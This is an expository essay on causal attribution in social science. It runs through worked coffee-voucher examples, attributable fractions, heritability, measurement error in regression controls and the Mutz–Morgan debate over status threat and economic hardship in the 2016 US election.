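The UN Population Fund's 2025 report *The Real Fertility Crisis* includes a YouGov survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Thirty-nine per cent cited financial limitations as a reason for having, or expecting to have, fewer children than they wanted. The figure was 58 per cent in South Korea and 19 per cent in Sweden. Only about 12 per cent cited infertility or difficulty conceiving.

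The survey is good evidence that many people see money as an obstacle, but the 39 per cent is not the share who would have had another child if they had been richer. Money is a respectable reason, and Mills would expect people to give it rather than say they valued their free time or doubted their relationship. People also chose from a list and could select several reasons, including some that made no difference to their decision. Some may have used the question to complain about the cost of living, as Moore's voters seem to have used theirs to declare their support.

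Economists have studied how money affects births by looking at places where governments introduced payments for new parents. Kevin Milligan (2005) compared fertility trends in the rest of Canada with those in Quebec, where a scheme paid families up to 8,000 Canadian dollars after a birth. He estimated that the scheme raised fertility by about 12 per cent overall and by about 25 per cent among families eligible for the largest payment. Spain introduced a payment of 2,500 euros per birth in 2007 and announced its abolition in 2010. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová estimated that births rose by about 3 per cent when it began and fell by about 6 per cent after it ended.

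These estimates are based on what parents did, so they do not depend on anyone's honesty or self-knowledge. But they assume that births would otherwise have followed a predictable course, and some parents may have brought forward a birth they had already planned. They also apply only to payments of a particular size. A 3 per cent rise is compatible with the UN survey, because 2,500 euros covers a small part of the cost of raising a child. A parent who cites money may be thinking of a larger flat or years of lost earnings, which a single payment would hardly cover.

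Lotteries provide much larger sums at random. David Cesarini and colleagues (2023) found that Swedish men who won more in lotteries were more likely to marry and had more children, but they found no discernible effect on how many children women had. They suggest that wealth made the men more attractive as partners. If so, a man who says he is childless because he lacks a suitable partner may be right, and so may a researcher who attributes his childlessness to his income.

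## When several causes can be separated and when they cannot

A childless man may say that he never met the right partner, a researcher may point to his low income, and both may be right. People then tend to ask how much of the outcome each cause accounts for. Whether that question has an answer depends on how the causes are related. In some cases it has an answer but the data needed to find it are missing, while in others no data could answer it.

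Suppose a company launches a new coffee. It randomly assigns shoppers to receive a discount voucher, a free sample, both or neither, and records what percentage of each group then choose the new coffee over their usual brand. The invented figures below show three possible sets of results.

| Shoppers received | Causes add up | Causes interact | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |
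| Voucher only | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Sample only | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Both | 40 | 60 | 60 |

When the causes add up, the voucher leads 20 more shoppers in every 100 to choose the coffee, with or without a sample, and the sample leads 10 more to choose it, with or without a voucher. Of the 40 per cent who choose the coffee after receiving both, 10 points are therefore due to neither gift, 20 to the voucher and 10 to the sample. This is the only column in which "How much was due to each?" has a single answer.

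### Causes that occur together

Suppose the company prints the voucher on the sample packet, so every shopper gets both or neither. Even if the two effects add up, the researcher sees only the figures 10 and 40. The 30 extra points could be 20 from the voucher and 10 from the sample, or 30 from one and none from the other, or 10 from each and 10 that arise only from the combination. Every split fits the data equally well. A million more shoppers would not help, because they would fall into the same two groups.

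The researcher needs a different kind of data, not more of the same, and can get it by handing out some vouchers without samples. Varying the marketing budget by region, as in the commercial case Gelman and Imbens quote, works the same way.

Causes that usually occur together can be separated, but their individual effects are estimated less precisely. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 shoppers, 480 receive both a voucher and a sample as gifts, 480 receive neither, 20 receive only the voucher and 20 receive only the sample. The estimated effect of the voucher on its own would be 20 points, give or take about 20. With 250 shoppers in each group, the margin would shrink to about 7 points.

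In a few cases nobody can create the missing combinations. For example, people's taste in music may depend on their age, their year of birth or the year of the survey. Age is the survey year minus the birth year, so changing one of the three always changes at least one of the others. Separating their effects requires an extra assumption, such as that one of them has no effect.

### Causes that interact

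When causes interact, a researcher can observe all four groups and still be unable to divide the effect between the causes. The voucher alone adds 10 points and the sample alone adds 10, but together they add 50. Among shoppers who received both, 60 per cent chose the coffee. Without the voucher, only 20 per cent would have chosen it, a loss of 40 points, or two-thirds of the total. Removing the sample instead would also lose 40 points, so the two shares add up to 133 per cent.

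If neither gift puts anyone off, these figures imply that at least 30 shoppers in every 100 choose the coffee only when they receive both. Perhaps they need to taste it before they like it, and even then will not pay full price. In the simplest case, another 10 need only the voucher, 10 need only the sample, and 10 would choose the coffee anyway. Withdrawing the voucher loses the 10 who need only that and the 30 who need both. Withdrawing the sample loses the 10 who need only that and the same 30, so adding the two losses counts those 30 twice.

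Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have a model for such cases. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome, and call each condition in the set a component cause. For example, a light comes on when someone flicks a switch, but it also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. People name the switch as the cause because it is usually the last condition to be met. For the 30 shoppers who need both gifts, the voucher and the sample are equally necessary components of one sufficient cause.

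Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer to show that the shares of cases due to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. Per 100,000 people a year, the rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If the differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases among people who do both (75 per cent), and drinking accounts for 8 (67 per cent). Epidemiologists call such a share an attributable fraction. The sum of these fractions has no upper limit, because one case can have many component causes.

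The shares of cases attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics overlooked this point when they replied that much less than 40 per cent was left after subtracting the shares attributable to smoking, diet and alcohol. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes that every case has only one cause. The estimate may still have been too high, but the critics' argument could not show that. A market researcher makes the same mistake by concluding that taste can account for at most 30 per cent of choices because price accounts for 70 per cent.

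Whether two causes interact also depends on the scale. Smoking quadruples the cancer rate in both drinkers and non-drinkers, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. There is an interaction in the number of cases, because smoking adds 3 cases among non-drinkers and 9 among drinkers. A researcher who wants to divide people or cases among the causes has to compare numbers of cases, because the shares may not add up even when there is no interaction on a ratio scale.

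### Dividing the credit by convention

Researchers can still calculate shares that add up. A popular method comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. With this method, the two gifts are introduced one at a time, in each order. If the voucher comes first, it raises the figure from 10 to 20 and the sample then raises it to 60, so the voucher gets 10 points and the sample 40. If the sample comes first, it gets 10 points and the voucher 40. Averaging the two orders gives each gift 25 points above the baseline of 10.

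Epidemiologists use the same calculation under the name "average attributable fraction". *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) applies it to ten risk factors for stroke. Ten factors can be removed in 3,628,800 orders, so the paper averages over a random selection of these orders.

Each order, taken alone, answers a practical question. If the company plans to withdraw the voucher and later the sample, it will lose 40 points and then 10. The average of 25 describes neither step. Adding the voucher changes the figure by 10 points among shoppers without samples and by 40 among those with them. The average change would be 25 if a coin toss had decided who got a sample, but that average doesn't apply if the company is asking about shoppers who received both. The Shapley division treats the causes alike and divides the whole total between them,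 so it is a reasonable way to split a bonus between the voucher team and the sample team, but it does not show what would happen if the company stopped either.

The philosopher Robert Northcott thinks the search for shares is misconceived. His *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) defines the strength of a cause much as Holland defines an effect, as a difference from a stated alternative with the background conditions unchanged. Northcott was replying to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who had contrasted physics with biology. Sober argued that gravity and electricity can be compared by the definite acceleration each gives a particle, but that genes and environment cannot be compared in this way because a plant without either would not grow at all. He concluded that different sciences understand causal responsibility differently.

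Northcott argues that one definition covers both. A plant's genes are responsible for all 145 centimetres of its height compared with having no genes, and its environment is responsible for all 145 compared with having no environment. The two together are also responsible for 145 centimetres, so no strength exceeds the total effect. In *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (2012), he rejects the idea of "a fixed pie of causal credit", using the battle of Waterloo as an example. He assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone, so each army made the whole difference between victory and defeat, however many soldiers it brought.

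On this account, a researcher can always ask how much difference a cause made, given a stated alternative and background. The answers add up to the total only if the causes do not interact, but they are more useful than the Shapley division for deciding what to change.

Two causes can also seem to compete because they explain different things. Northcott's example is the timing of the first atomic bombing. Fine weather explains why it happened on 6 August 1945 rather than a few days later, and Japan's reluctance to surrender explains why it happened in 1945 rather than in a later year. He scores an explanation by adding the probability of the actual outcome given the cause to the probability of the contrasting outcome had the cause been different. A score of 2 is the maximum, and 1 usually means no explanation. In his illustrative figures for the choice of day, the weather scores 1.9 and Japan's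 attitude 1.1. For the choice of year, Japan's attitude scores higher than the weather. Similarly, the light may explain why Anna took her flat rather than the darker one next door, and the short walk to work may explain why she was looking in that street.

### Two meanings of "unrelated"

When people call two causes unrelated, they may mean that the causes are uncorrelated, so that people who have one are no more likely to have the other. They may also mean that the causes do not interact, so that each has the same effect regardless of the other.

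If the voucher and the sample are uncorrelated, a researcher can find the voucher's average effect by comparing shoppers who have one with shoppers who do not. When the causes interact and half the shoppers have samples, that effect is 25 points, the average of 10 points without a sample and 40 with one. The figure is correct for that mix of shoppers, but it would be 13 points if one shopper in ten had a sample and 37 if nine in ten did. So even when the causes are uncorrelated, the researcher cannot assume the figure holds in another population or use it to say what share of the choices the voucher produced.

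If the causes do not interact, both of those claims are legitimate, but the researcher still has to measure the effects. Suppose the effects add up, and 80 per cent of shoppers with vouchers have samples, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The coffee is then chosen by 38 per cent of shoppers with vouchers and 12 per cent of those without. The difference of 26 percentage points overstates the voucher's true effect of 20, because the samples are a confounder.

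Random assignment makes causes uncorrelated, but they can still interact. "Price and taste are unrelated" could therefore be true if it means that the two are uncorrelated, and false if it means that the effect of price on preference doesn't depend on taste.

### Dividing differences between people

When researchers cannot divide an outcome among its causes, they often divide up its variation instead. Analysis of variance splits the differences between people into a part associated with each factor and a part associated with the factors' interaction. Heritability, for example, is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by checking whether identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do.

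Political attitudes are substantially heritable by this measure. According to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, a large study of twins and their relatives in Virginia put the heritability of conservatism at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women, and a study of twins who grew up apart put it at 0.56. Heritability describes differences among people in a population, so these figures don't mean that a little over half of any one person's conservatism comes from genes.

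In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But when one man only prepares mortar for his partner to build with, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick in the wall is a senseless way to work out each man's share. Genes and environment are like the mortar and bricks, so it makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height are due to each. Analysis of variance avoids this problem by measuring people's differences from the average, but Lewontin argues that this answers a different question, which researchers have mistaken for the original one.

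The answer to this new question depends on how common each cause is in the population. Take the coffee example in which the causes interact. If half the shoppers have vouchers and, independently, half have samples, each gift accounts for 42 per cent of the variation between the groups, and their interaction accounts for the rest. If 90 per cent have samples, the voucher accounts for 82 per cent and the sample for 13, although no shopper responds any differently. If everyone had a sample, it would account for none of the variation, yet withdrawing it would still lower the result by 40 points among shoppers with vouchers.

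Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl that develops yellow shanks when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one develop the trait and attributes it to genes. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, attributes it to diet. Both the genes and the yellow corn are necessary in every bird that develops the trait.

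Twin research on attitudes suggests the same dependence on the population. One study of people aged about 9 to 75 found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before age 20 but significant signs of it afterwards. The genes had not changed, but their effect on attitudes, or the variety of environments people lived in, may have.

High heritability does not show that an attitude is hard to change, or that genes act on it directly. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the people they reject earn less. In an analysis of variance, "economic success" would count as heritable, although the discrimination is a social cause that a society could remove.

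Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects of genes and environment simply add up, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, and the analysis can reveal how the causes work. Northcott points out that even then it may be a poor guide to what to change. He imagines a farmer whose corn plants average 110 centimetres in height. A third of the plants receive each of three fertilisers, and a third belong to each of three strains. The factors do not interact, and fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variation as strain does. Yet planting only the best strain would add 5 centimetres to the average, while raising the share of plants on the best fertiliser from a third to 40 per cent would add 3, so the farmer should change the strain if these are her only options.

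Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin's examples blur the line between statistical effects and measurable factors, which obscures how hard it is to get from patterns in a trait to the genes and conditions behind it. His criticism makes it harder to interpret heritability causally. Taken at face value, a heritability of 0.56 describes how differences in conservatism were distributed among the people in one study, not how much of any person's opinions came from their genes.

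### Causes in a chain

The childless man's income and his lack of a partner can both be causes of his childlessness if one leads to the other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 per cent of richer men and 40 per cent of poorer men find a partner, that half the men with partners have a child, and that no man without a partner does. Then 30 per cent of the richer men and 20 per cent of the poorer men become fathers. Being richer raises the chance of fatherhood by 10 percentage points, and having a partner raises it by 50.

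A researcher with good data can measure the effects of income and partnership on fatherhood, but cannot divide the credit between them. Income adds its 10 points only by helping men find partners, so those points also come from having a partner. A researcher who compared richer and poorer men with the same partnership status would find no difference in fatherhood, and might wrongly conclude that income did not matter. Researchers can ask how much of income's effect passes through partnership, the mediator, but this splits up the effect of income alone and still does not divide the credit for fatherhood between the two causes.

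Northcott argues that a cause's position in a chain does not determine its importance, though people often think earlier causes matter more. Northcott's example is the historian A. H. M. Jones, who ranked barbarian invasions above internal decay as a cause of Rome's fall because the decay was partly an effect of the invasions. But an early event might raise the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.2, and a later one might raise it from 0.2 to 0.7. Likewise, tracing a preference back to someone's childhood does not show that childhood mattered more than what happened last week.

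The order of the causes still matters to anyone who wants to intervene. In an example from Ferguson and colleagues, a better diet prevents some strokes and also lowers blood pressure, so a later programme to treat blood pressure prevents fewer strokes than it would have otherwise. To estimate this, researchers have to specify in advance which factors influence which others, and the estimates depend on getting those relationships right.

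### Causes that are each enough

In the last column of the coffee table, either gift alone persuades the same 50 shoppers in every 100. Among shoppers who received both, withdrawing just one gift changes nothing. Each gift therefore gets a share of zero by the method that gave 133 per cent for causes that interact, although withdrawing both would lose all 50 shoppers.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is a problem for the counterfactual definition of a cause, which implies that neither gift caused these shoppers' choices. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who called such events redundant causes because either one alone would have produced the effect, but the effect would not have occurred if both had been absent.

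An experiment with all four groups can show that either gift is enough, but not which one moved a particular shopper who received both. Other evidence sometimes can. In an example of Sober's that Northcott discusses, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, and Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot killed Moriarty even though Moriarty would have died anyway. Likewise, a shopper may have put the coffee in her basket because she liked the sample, before she found the voucher in her bag. The order of events then shows that the sample was the cause. If she weighed both at once and either would have convinced her, there may be nothing further to find out.

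Northcott says that Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, and none compared with only Watson shooting. This explains why people are drawn to both answers, but it doesn't settle which comparison to use. Northcott concedes that philosophers don't usually interpret "if Holmes had not shot" to mean that Watson didn't shoot either.

A cause may only make something happen sooner. Gatto and Campbell count an exposure as a cause of someone's disease if, without it, the disease would not have begun when it did. Only some of these are "excess" cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. The parents who had a planned baby early to collect a birth payment are not excess cases. The payment caused the birth to happen when it did, but a study that counted their children ten years later would find no effect. Gatto and Campbell warn that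 redundancy can make a true cause look like no cause, and it need not be rare. In one of their examples, two complete causes of a disease share one condition, and each also requires one of its own, which for the first is the exposure under study. If 40 per cent of people have the shared condition and, independently, 40 per cent have the condition specific to the second cause, 16 per cent of exposed people have both complete causes.

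Causes can be redundant even when their average effects add up exactly. The first column of the coffee table could come from a population in which 10 shoppers in every 100 need both gifts and another 10 would respond to either, because the two groups cancel out in the averages. The researcher can still say that the voucher added 20 points to the group's total, but not that it was the only cause for the shoppers it persuaded.

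Anna may be one of these people, if either the light or the short walk to work alone would have been enough to make her sign. A researcher who changed only the light would see no effect and might dismiss her explanation. To find out that the light mattered to her, the researcher would have to lengthen the walk as well.

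## Explaining preferences from data nobody randomised

Researchers cannot choose at random who loses a job, or who comes to feel that people like them are losing their place in society. To study whether such experiences change votes, they usually have to compare people who already differ in them.

One well-known example is the argument over why Americans elected Donald Trump in 2016. Some scholars and many journalists pointed to economic hardship. Others pointed to status threat, the feeling among members of a dominant group that their group is losing its position. The same people may experience both, so a researcher who compares threatened voters with unthreatened ones could mistake an effect of hardship for an effect of threat. The usual remedy is to control for hardship in a regression.

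### What "controlling for" a motive does

A regression is a formula that predicts an outcome from several factors at once. It resembles the weighted sum that researchers use to estimate attribute weights, except that here they compare different people rather than one person's choices:

Support for Trump = *a* + *b* × hardship + *c* × status threat + error

A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the errors as small as possible overall. The coefficient *c* is the predicted difference in support between two people who report equal hardship but differ by one unit in status threat. "Holding hardship constant" refers only to this comparison, since the researcher doesn't change anyone's hardship. To treat *c* as a causal effect, the researcher has to assume that the formula leaves out no confounder.

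When all three variables have a standard deviation of 1, *c* depends only on the correlations between threat (T), hardship (H) and support (S):

*c* = (*r*(T,S) − *r*(H,S) × *r*(H,T)) / (1 − *r*(H,T)²)

The numerator is the correlation between threat and support minus the part that arises because threatened people also tend to face hardship. Suppose that only hardship affects support, and that hardship has a correlation of 0.5 with both support and status threat. Threat will then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with support. The formula gives (0.25 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0, so the regression correctly shows no effect of threat.

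### Motives that researchers measure badly

In practice the researcher has only people's answers to questions about hardship. Some people misread a question, round their income or answer on an unusually bad day. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If the hardship question has a reliability of 0.6, its correlations with everything else are multiplied by √0.6, or about 0.77.

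| | Hardship measured perfectly | Hardship measured with reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of hardship with support | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of hardship with threat | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of threat with support | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coefficient of hardship | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Coefficient of threat | 0 | 0.12 |

The coefficient of threat is now (0.25 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 0.12, although threat still has no effect. Among people who give the same answer about hardship, those who are actually worse off also tend to feel more threatened, so their threat scores contain information about hardship that is missing from their answers.

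A larger survey makes the mistake more likely. The false coefficient would be statistically significant about one time in five with 100 people, but more than nine times in ten with 1,000.

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation that controlled for the ratings, ice-cream sales appeared to predict drowning 92 per cent of the time.

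A reliability of 0.4 is considered fairly typical of a single question in psychology, while researchers usually accept about 0.8 for a scale of several questions. A comparison between hardship and status threat can therefore depend on how many questions a survey asks about each. If a researcher measures threat with six questions and hardship with one, threat may look more important simply because the survey measures it more reliably.

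Two imperfect measures of the same thing can also appear to have separate effects. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, two measures of the same trait each have a reliability of 0.8, and the trait correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. In more than 65 per cent of samples of 300 people, a regression will wrongly indicate that both measures matter independently.

The remedy is to include the measurement error in the model. In the hardship example, a researcher who knew that the reliability was 0.6 could divide the two hardship correlations by √0.6, recover their true value of 0.5 and find that threat has no effect. A researcher who wrongly assumed 0.8 would still get a coefficient of 0.08 for threat. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend that researchers who measured a variable with only one question try a range of plausible reliabilities and check whether their conclusion holds.

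### Controlling for a consequence

Even perfect measurement does not help if the researcher controls for the wrong thing. For example, Stephen Morgan's *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) used a survey of voters taken just before the 2016 election. Among white voters choosing between Trump and Hillary Clinton, support for Trump was 24.2 percentage points higher among those without a bachelor's degree, after controlling for sex, age, religiosity and income. Also controlling for party identification reduced the gap to 9.7 points.

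If education influences which party people join, and party influences their vote, then holding party constant removes part of education's effect, just as comparing only men with partners would hide the effect of income on fatherhood. But if party comes first, perhaps because parents pass on their politics and also influence whether their children go to college, then party is a confounder and the 24.2 is the misleading figure. Both orders fit the same survey answers, so the researcher needs other evidence to determine the order.

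The political scientist Diana Mutz, whose work Morgan was criticising, defends holding party constant. In *Response to Morgan*, Mutz (2018) cites research showing that people form party attachments early and rarely change them. She adds that education has no consistent link with party, since Democrats were once more common among Americans without degrees but have been more common among graduates from 2010 onwards. The research on stability supports her, but the reversal is weaker evidence, because it could mean that education does affect party and that the direction of its effect changed.

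### Voters who adopt their candidate's views

A regression also cannot show which of two related things came first. If people who oppose immigration vote for a candidate who opposes it, they may have chosen him for his policy, or they may have liked him first and then adopted his view.

Political scientists had often found that when a campaign drew attention to an issue, voters' opinions on it became more closely linked to their choice of candidate. They inferred that voters were giving the issue more weight, which they called priming. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, pointed out that the link would also grow stronger if voters learned where their candidate stood and came to agree with him. One of his cases was the 2000 US presidential campaign, in which George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes. In an autumn survey, a Bush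 supporter who had disliked the idea in spring but had since accepted it would look the same as someone who had chosen Bush because of it.

To distinguish the two, Lenz used panel data, from interviews with the same people at different times. If voters were giving the issue more weight, their earlier opinions should predict who later moved towards Bush. If they were following a leader, their earlier support for Bush should predict who later changed their opinion. In four supposed cases of priming, Lenz found little evidence that voters had given the issue more weight. Many had learned their preferred party's or candidate's position and then adopted it.

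This may depend on how settled an opinion is. *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014) argues that attention to an issue usually makes people act on firmly held attitudes, but leads them to change weaker ones to fit their existing loyalties. Few people have firm views on the details of pension policy, so we might expect voters to follow a leader on them. Racial attitudes, which might seem more settled, may also follow party loyalty. Niskanen Center's *How our politics changes our racial views and identities* describes research by Andrew Engelhardt, who found that white Americans' party loyalties often predicted later changes in their racial attitudes better than their racial attitudes predicted later changes in party loyalty. It also describes a study by Alexander Agadjanian and Dean Lacey in which some people who moved to Trump in 2016 stopped identifying as Hispanic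 or mixed race and began identifying as white. Self-reported race, which researchers routinely treat as a fixed background variable, can therefore be partly a consequence of the vote.

A voter may sincerely say she backs a candidate because of his views on trade when she in fact backed him first and then came to share those views. The students who watched the cold teacher made a similar mistake when they said his accent had made them dislike him.

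### Status threat and hardship in the 2016 election

All of these problems arise in the dispute between Mutz and Morgan. In *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, Mutz (2018) analysed a survey company's interviews with the same group of about 1,200 Americans in October 2012 and October 2016. She measured how much more warmly each person felt towards the Republican candidate than the Democratic one, and how they voted.

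Her main analysis was a fixed-effects regression, which compares each person with themselves four years earlier. *Improving the Interpretation of Fixed Effects Regression Results* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) explains that this removes every confounder that does not change over time. For example, a person's childhood cannot explain why they felt warmer towards the Republican in 2016 than in 2012. The method cannot remove confounders that do change.

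Mutz found that people whose incomes had fallen, who had lost a job or who felt worse off were no more likely than others to move towards Trump. People were more likely to move towards him if their social dominance orientation had risen, meaning they had become more accepting of some groups ranking above others. The same was true if they now saw his position on trade or China as closer to their own, or the Democratic candidate's as further away. Mutz treats these changes in orientation and perception as signs of status threat. On trade, the average voter placed both parties' candidates at the middle of the scale in 2012, but by 2016 was more than twice as far from Clinton as from Trump.

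She thinks it unlikely that people chose Trump first and then adopted his views, because people usually follow leaders they have long supported, and these voters had only just switched. Public opinion had also moved towards Trump's position only on trade, and away from it on immigration.

This is a reasonable answer for people's own opinions but not for the distances between voters and candidates, which accounted for more of her results. People tend to believe that a candidate they like agrees with them. Mutz argues that this tendency cancels out because it was present in both years, which is true of someone who liked the same party's candidate both times. But someone who moved from Barack Obama to Trump would probably have seen Obama in 2012 and Trump in 2016 as closer to their own views than they were, so the error would not cancel out for the voters who matter most.

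### Disagreements about definitions

Much of the dispute is about what the questions measure. Mutz counts opposition to free trade, fear of China and opposition to immigration as signs of status threat. Morgan counts views on trade and China as economic interests, and puts immigration, isolationism and fear of terrorism into a mixed group that he calls "material interests and foreign policy".

The effect of these labels is clearest in a second survey, which Mutz used to study why people without degrees favoured Trump more than people with degrees did. The figures are Morgan's estimates of how many points higher Trump's share was among people without degrees, after holding different sets of attitudes constant. The first two columns cover all respondents and also hold party identification constant. The last column covers only white respondents and doesn't hold party identification constant.

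| Held constant, besides background | Mutz's grouping | Morgan's grouping | Morgan's grouping, his preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 8.4 | 8.4 | 24.2 |
| Economic variables | 7.1 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Economic variables and the mixed group | | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Status-threat variables | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The first two columns use the same survey answers. Mutz's economic variables explain little of the gap, while Morgan's explain about half of it, mainly because he moved several questions from one list to the other. He concludes that the two explanations are probably tied. This slightly overstates the economic side, because his economic variables match the status-threat variables only when he adds the mixed group, which includes worry about terrorism. But he is right that the two sets of attitudes overlap too much for these data to show how much each contributed.

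In her reply, Mutz says the reclassification accounts for most of their disagreement. She cites many studies showing that people's views on trade and immigration depend on what they think these do to the country, and hardly at all on their own job, industry or income. This is good evidence against the idea that people oppose trade because it has hurt them personally. It is weaker evidence against Morgan, whose definition of economic motives also includes hopes that a policy will shift the economy in favour of people like oneself, and blame for how it has treated them. A man with a secure job who thinks imports have ruined his town has an economic motive by Morgan's definition but not by Mutz's, and more survey answers would not show which definition is right.

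Better questions could separate some of the motives. The survey asked whether China was an opportunity or a threat to "our jobs and security", so people who feared unemployment and people who feared war would give the same answer. Political Violence at a Glance's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Status* argues that neither side considered the security risks of China's rise, which need not involve status or money. Discussing the exchange, the political scientist Fiorina (2024) remarks that one scholar's cultural variable may be another's economic one. Researchers could also avoid such labels by randomly varying what a hypothetical candidate promises.

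### Disagreements about the data

Better data could settle other disagreements. Morgan reran the fixed-effects analysis of warmth towards the candidates with fewer variables. Seven economic variables accounted for 8.5 per cent of the variation in how people's feelings changed, while immigration views and social dominance orientation accounted for 3.5 per cent. He took this as evidence that economic interests mattered at least as much.

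Nearly all of the economic variables' advantage comes from one question, whether the national economy was getting better or worse, which accounts for 7.9 per cent on its own. Mutz had included this question in her panel analysis but discounted it, because people judge the economy by whether their own party is in power. Her reply cites studies in which these judgements reversed almost overnight when the presidency changed hands. On this point the evidence favours Mutz, because a change of president cannot transform the economy in a day. Morgan accepts that Trump's voters may have been repeating his criticisms of Obama, but adds that they may equally have expressed more support for social hierarchy because they had decided to vote for Trump.

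Later research suggests that Morgan was right to worry about this. *Complicating the Role of White Racial Attitudes and Anti-Immigrant Sentiment* used a panel of more than 5,000 people whom YouGov interviewed several times during the 2016 campaign. It concludes that much of the link between white Americans' racial attitudes and support for Trump probably arose because his supporters changed their answers to fit their choice. *Trumped by race* raises another possibility, that the link grew stronger between 2012 and 2016 because Democrats' racial attitudes changed.

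The panel also included only 51 people who switched parties between the elections, 25 from Obama to Trump and 26 from Mitt Romney to Clinton. Morgan found from Mutz's code that the analysis of votes, which Mutz had described as a fixed-effects regression, was an ordinary regression that left out race and education. Mutz concedes that she described it badly, but explains that a fixed-effects version would have dropped everyone who voted the same way twice, so she could not have compared those who changed with those who did not. That is a fair reason to use another method, but the one she used does not protect against confounding in the way her main analysis does.

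A fixed-effects regression also cannot show how income affects people whose income stays the same. In Morgan's example, 55 voters had incomes between $20,000 and $24,999 in 2012, and 21 of them were in the same bracket in 2016. If some of these 21 turned to Trump because they were tired of being poor, the analysis could not attribute that change to income. Mutz accepts that she could not identify such a voter's motive, but says that if stagnation had mattered, people whose incomes stayed flat while others' rose should have moved towards Trump, and they did not. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* similarly criticises her measures for capturing changes within one election cycle but not the long-term course of people's economic lives.

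Mutz's finding about short-term hardship is nevertheless fairly robust. In Morgan's own analysis, changes in household income and in whether people were looking for work were almost unrelated to changes in their feelings about the candidates. People who felt their finances had improved became cooler towards the Republican, but this link disappeared once he controlled for their view of the national economy. Mutz's claim that status threat caused people to choose Trump is less secure, because it depends on the disputed labels and on the order in which attitudes and votes changed.

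The two also disagree about what a coefficient can explain. Mutz points out that an issue can influence many votes and still not account for the result. People who turned against immigration moved towards Trump, but a larger number had become more favourable to it, so she estimates that the issue reduced his support overall. The economy had also improved, so even if voters had responded strongly to their finances, the change should have helped Clinton. Rising social dominance orientation did raise the predicted probability of a Republican vote, but only by about one percentage point.

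Morgan replied that she had misread that result as well. According to his rejoinder, quoted in Statistical Modeling's *Continuing discussion of status threat and presidential elections* (2019), her estimates imply that social dominance orientation had an effect of 0.206 on warmth towards Romney in 2012 and 0.184 on warmth towards Trump in 2016. Her model therefore gives no evidence that Trump appealed to this attitude more than Romney had, although this does not contradict Mutz's claim that people's scores had risen.

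The answer may also depend on whom researchers study. Morgan prefers to analyse white voters, because the popular explanation was about the white working class. Mutz objects that this leaves out many of the Americans who had fared worst economically, and that they did not turn to Trump in large numbers. But *The Differential Effects of Economic Conditions and Racial Attitudes* (2019) found that racial attitudes strongly predicted how white people voted, while among people of colour, local economic distress was strongly associated with not voting. Hardship may therefore have affected the election by keeping some people from voting, which an analysis of choices between Trump and Clinton would miss.

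### Natural experiments and divided Germany

An event that people did not choose can expose some of them to a possible cause and not others. If the exposure is unrelated to their earlier preferences, researchers call it a natural experiment and can treat it almost as if they had assigned it at random. The Swedish lotteries come close to random assignment, but political events rarely come as close.

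The division of Germany after the Second World War looked like a natural experiment. Germans did not choose where the border ran, and for about four decades those on one side lived under a communist government while those on the other lived in a market economy. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used the division to ask whether a political system changes what people want from the state. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), they reason that if it did not, East and West Germans should not differ systematically after reunification in 1990. If it did, East Germans might have either turned against the state or grown used to relying on it.

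*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, and that the difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. The two groups' views were moving closer together, and the earlier version of the paper (2005) gives an estimate of one to two generations for the difference to disappear.

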